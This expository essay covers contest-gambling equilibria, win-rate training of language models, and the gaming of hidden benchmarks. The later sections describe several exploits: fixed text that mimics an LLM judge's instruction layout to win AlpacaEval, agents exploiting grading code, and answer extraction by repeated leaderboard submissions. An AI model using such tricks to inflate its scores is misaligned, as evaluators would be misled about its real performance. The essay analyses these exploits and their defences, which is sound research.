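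In a peer group, the benchmark's distribution comes from other agents, who are also choosing how much risk to take. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models such a contest. Each of n players starts with an amount x0 that moves up and down at random. Each player sees only her own amount and decides when to stop, but must stop if it reaches zero. The player who stops at the highest amount wins the prize. Their example is an online casino tournament in which players cannot see each other's chips. Some casinos show a leaderboard with a delay, but players can hide their results by playing only near the end, which leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

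In the driftless case, the amount is as likely to rise as to fall, so playing on does not change the expected amount. Stopping at once is still not a stable strategy. Feng and Hobson (2016) explain in *Gambling in Contests with Random Initial Law* that a player whose result is predictable is easy to beat by a small margin. If one of two players keeps her 100 chips, the other can play until he has 101 or nothing, and he wins with probability 100/101, or about 99 percent.

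In equilibrium, each player's final amount is at most x with probability

F(x) = (x / (n x0))^(1/(n-1))

for x between 0 and n x0. With two players this is a uniform distribution from 0 to 2x0, the same shape that Kim and colleagues found in their contest with effort.

A player who stops at x beats one rival with probability F(x), and all n - 1 rivals with probability F(x)^(n-1), which equals x/(n x0). This probability rises linearly with x, like the chance of passing the secret uniform mark, so no player can gain by changing the spread of her results below n x0. Going above n x0 doesn't help, because stopping at n x0 already wins for certain. Since a driftless process cannot give anyone an average above x0, no strategy can win with probability greater than x0/(n x0) = 1/n. *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (Feng and Hobson, 2018) uses this idea in a short proof of the equilibrium.

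The mean of an amount that cannot be negative is the area between its distribution function and 1. For F this is

mean = n x0 - n x0 × (n - 1)/n = x0

so the players neither gain nor lose on average. The spread of their results, however, grows quickly with the number of rivals. The table assumes that everyone starts with 100 chips.

| Players | Highest possible amount | Average | Median | Standard deviation |
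|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 50 | 113 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 206 |

With ten players, half the results are 2 chips or fewer. An organiser who looked only at the average would see no problem.

If the game favours the casino, playing on also lowers the average. Seel and Strack's formula for two players gives the following results, again with 100 chips each.

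| Chance of doubling the stake before losing it all | Average final amount |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100.0 |
| 47.5% | 98.5 |
| 27% | 92.3 |
| 12% | 91.4 |
| 0.7% | 94.2 |

Players lose the most when the odds are bad but not terrible. When the odds are terrible, rivals seldom get far above their starting amount, so a player does not need to play for long to compete with them. Improving the odds from 0.7 to 12 percent therefore increases the players' average loss from 5.8 to 8.6 chips. Seel and Strack (2012) call the equilibrium outcome unique, but the abstract of the published version, *Gambling in contests* (2013), refers only to "a Nash equilibrium".

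Feng and Hobson's 2018 paper adds a supervisor who penalizes any losing player who would have reached a winning amount by playing on. This has the same effect as adding rivals. With two players and a penalty as large as the prize, each player behaves as if there were three, and the highest possible amount rises from 200 to 300. A penalty for having played past a winning amount makes players stop sooner, and penalizing both mistakes restores the original distribution.

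Private differences between players can make gambling unnecessary. In Feng and Hobson's 2016 model, two players draw their starting amounts at random and keep them secret. If every amount from 0 to 200 is equally likely, both players should stop at once, because each player's chance of winning is proportional to the amount they hold, and a fair gamble would not improve it. If the starting amounts are all between 50 and 150, the players gamble until their final amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 200.

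*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) tested the two-player model in a laboratory experiment. Each subject watched a number that started at 15, moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, and fell on average. Subjects could not see their rival's number. As predicted, they kept playing even though playing on lowered their expected final number, and their final numbers were lowest when the odds were moderately bad.

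But the same subjects behaved similarly when they played without a rival, where anyone who maximises expected utility should stop at once. With the worst odds, they were even less likely to stop immediately when playing alone than when competing. Something other than the contest, perhaps enjoyment of the gamble, therefore caused some of the risk-taking. The subjects' behaviour matches the model's predictions, but it doesn't confirm the model's explanation for that behaviour.

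### Language models trained to beat unseen answers

Win-rate training applies the same mathematics to language models. A judge compares the model's answer with one from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model, and the training program rewards wins. The model never sees the answer it has to beat. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that the win rate equals the average of Q(r), where r is the quality of the model's answer and Q is the distribution function of the quality of the reference model's answers to the same prompt. This is Castagnoli and Li Calzi's equation, with Q as the utility function.

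Both models receive the same prompt. A hard prompt lowers the quality of both answers, so their results are correlated across prompts. But for a given prompt, each model samples its answer independently, and the equivalence holds with a separate curve for each prompt. An answer of quality 6 might beat 90 percent of the reference's answers to a hard question and only 20 percent of its answers to an easy one.

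The training program does not have to run a new comparison each time, because only the distribution matters. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that a designer can estimate the distribution once for each prompt from a stored set of reference answers, then reward each new answer by the share of stored answers it beats. This also reduces noise. A single comparison gives an answer at the 90th percentile a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 stored answers, the standard deviation falls to 0.03. Since the stored answers do not change during training, the model cannot raise its reward by making them worse, as it could if its own samples were the benchmark.

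There are good reasons to train on wins instead of average quality. *Faster WIND* (2024) notes that common tests also report win rates, and that the method needs no separate reward model if something can compare two answers. Gui and colleagues add that comparisons show which answer is better but not by how much, so an average quality score has no clear meaning when the designer has only comparisons. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone.

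Like all rank signals, this one penalises a dangerous answer no more than any other losing answer. Suppose a model can answer medical questions in two styles. A cautious answer always ranks at the 90th percentile of the reference's answers. A bold one ranks at the 95th percentile 98 percent of the time and is dangerously wrong otherwise. The bold style wins 0.98 × 0.95 = 93 percent of comparisons and the cautious one 90 percent, so training favours the bold style. Keeping the reference's answers secret doesn't prevent this, because the model can use the bold style without seeing them.

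Win rates also don't show how much an improvement is worth. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score, beats a single answer from the same model with probability n/(n + 1). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the intuition that each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, since they all come from the same model, and n of them belong to the best-of-n side.

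The best of eight answers therefore wins 89 percent of the time on every prompt, whether the answers range from useless to excellent or hardly differ. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence from the reference. Optimising win rate thus changes the model's answers as much on prompts where the change hardly matters as on prompts where it matters a great deal.

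A designer who expects users to request several answers and keep the best may want more variance. Matrenok and colleagues derive the reward that suits this case. When a strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference, the reward for an answer at percentile u, written as a fraction, is approximately

u^k

where k is the number of answers the user requests. The higher k is, the more convex this curve becomes. With k = 4, an answer at the median earns 0.06, while a coin flip between the 10th and 90th percentiles earns 0.33 on average, although both win half their single comparisons. Here the added variance serves the user, who throws the weaker answers away. Someone who reads only one answer gets the variance without the benefit.

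### Hidden scoring rules and hidden tests

All these results assume that the judge is sound. If the judge or the scoring program has a flaw, an agent may be able to win without knowing anything about the benchmark. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a program that gave the same text in reply to every question. It won most of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge treated it as part of the comparison. The program never saw the baseline's answers. An organiser can look for such flaws by submitting fixed, meaningless answers and checking whether they lose.

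Hiding the scoring program may make its flaws harder to find. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, only agents that could read the grading code found the way to slow the reference program, but this happened only twice, so the evidence is weak. Even when the code is hidden, an agent that gets a score for every attempt can learn about the scoring rule.

Repeated scores can also reveal the answers to a hidden test. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports the percentage of correct answers after each submission. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits many sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below 50 percent, she reverses all of its answers, which puts it above 50. She then answers each question by majority vote among her sets. She can expect a score of about 60 percent after 100 submissions and about 79 percent after 1,000, but she would still expect only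 50 percent on new questions.

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In this example, random submissions have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With a margin of 5 points, fewer than one in a thousand would rise that far above 50 percent, so the contestant would learn almost nothing from them. However, the margin also hides small improvements from honest contestants.

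A second hidden test can show whether scores on the first carry over to new tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a competition in which AI agents handled maintenance tasks for industrial equipment such as chillers. All teams used the same language model. In one track they improved how it planned a task, and in the other how it carried out a fixed plan. Each team could make up to 50 submissions and see its score on 11 scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 new scenarios with unfamiliar types of equipment.

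| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | -0.13 |

In planning, teams with high public scores usually did well on the hidden scenarios too, although scores fell by 11 points on average. Part of that fall may come from choosing each team's luckiest submission, and part from the unfamiliar equipment. In execution, the average hardly changed, but the public and hidden rankings did not agree at all. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance.

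That conclusion is too strong for 13 teams. A 95 percent interval for the execution correlation runs from roughly -0.6 to +0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. With only 11 scenarios, a score near 55 percent has a standard deviation of about 15 points from luck alone. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two such tests of the same skill would correlate at only about 0.3. The result shows that the public ranking was unreliable, but it does not show whether teams had tailored their agents to the public scenarios.

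The final ranking also gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one. The team that led the public execution leaderboard completed 8 of the 11 public scenarios but only 5 of the hidden ones. Two other teams each completed 5 public scenarios and 7 hidden ones. The leader still received 57.3 points for execution, compared with 46.4 for each of the other two, and won the competition.

The scoring formula also contained a mistake. Ten percent of the score was supposed to depend on how closely the meaning of an agent's output matched the expected answer. The organisers combined this measure, which ran from 0 to 1, with scores that ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points in either track. On the correct scale, it would have reversed the top two places.
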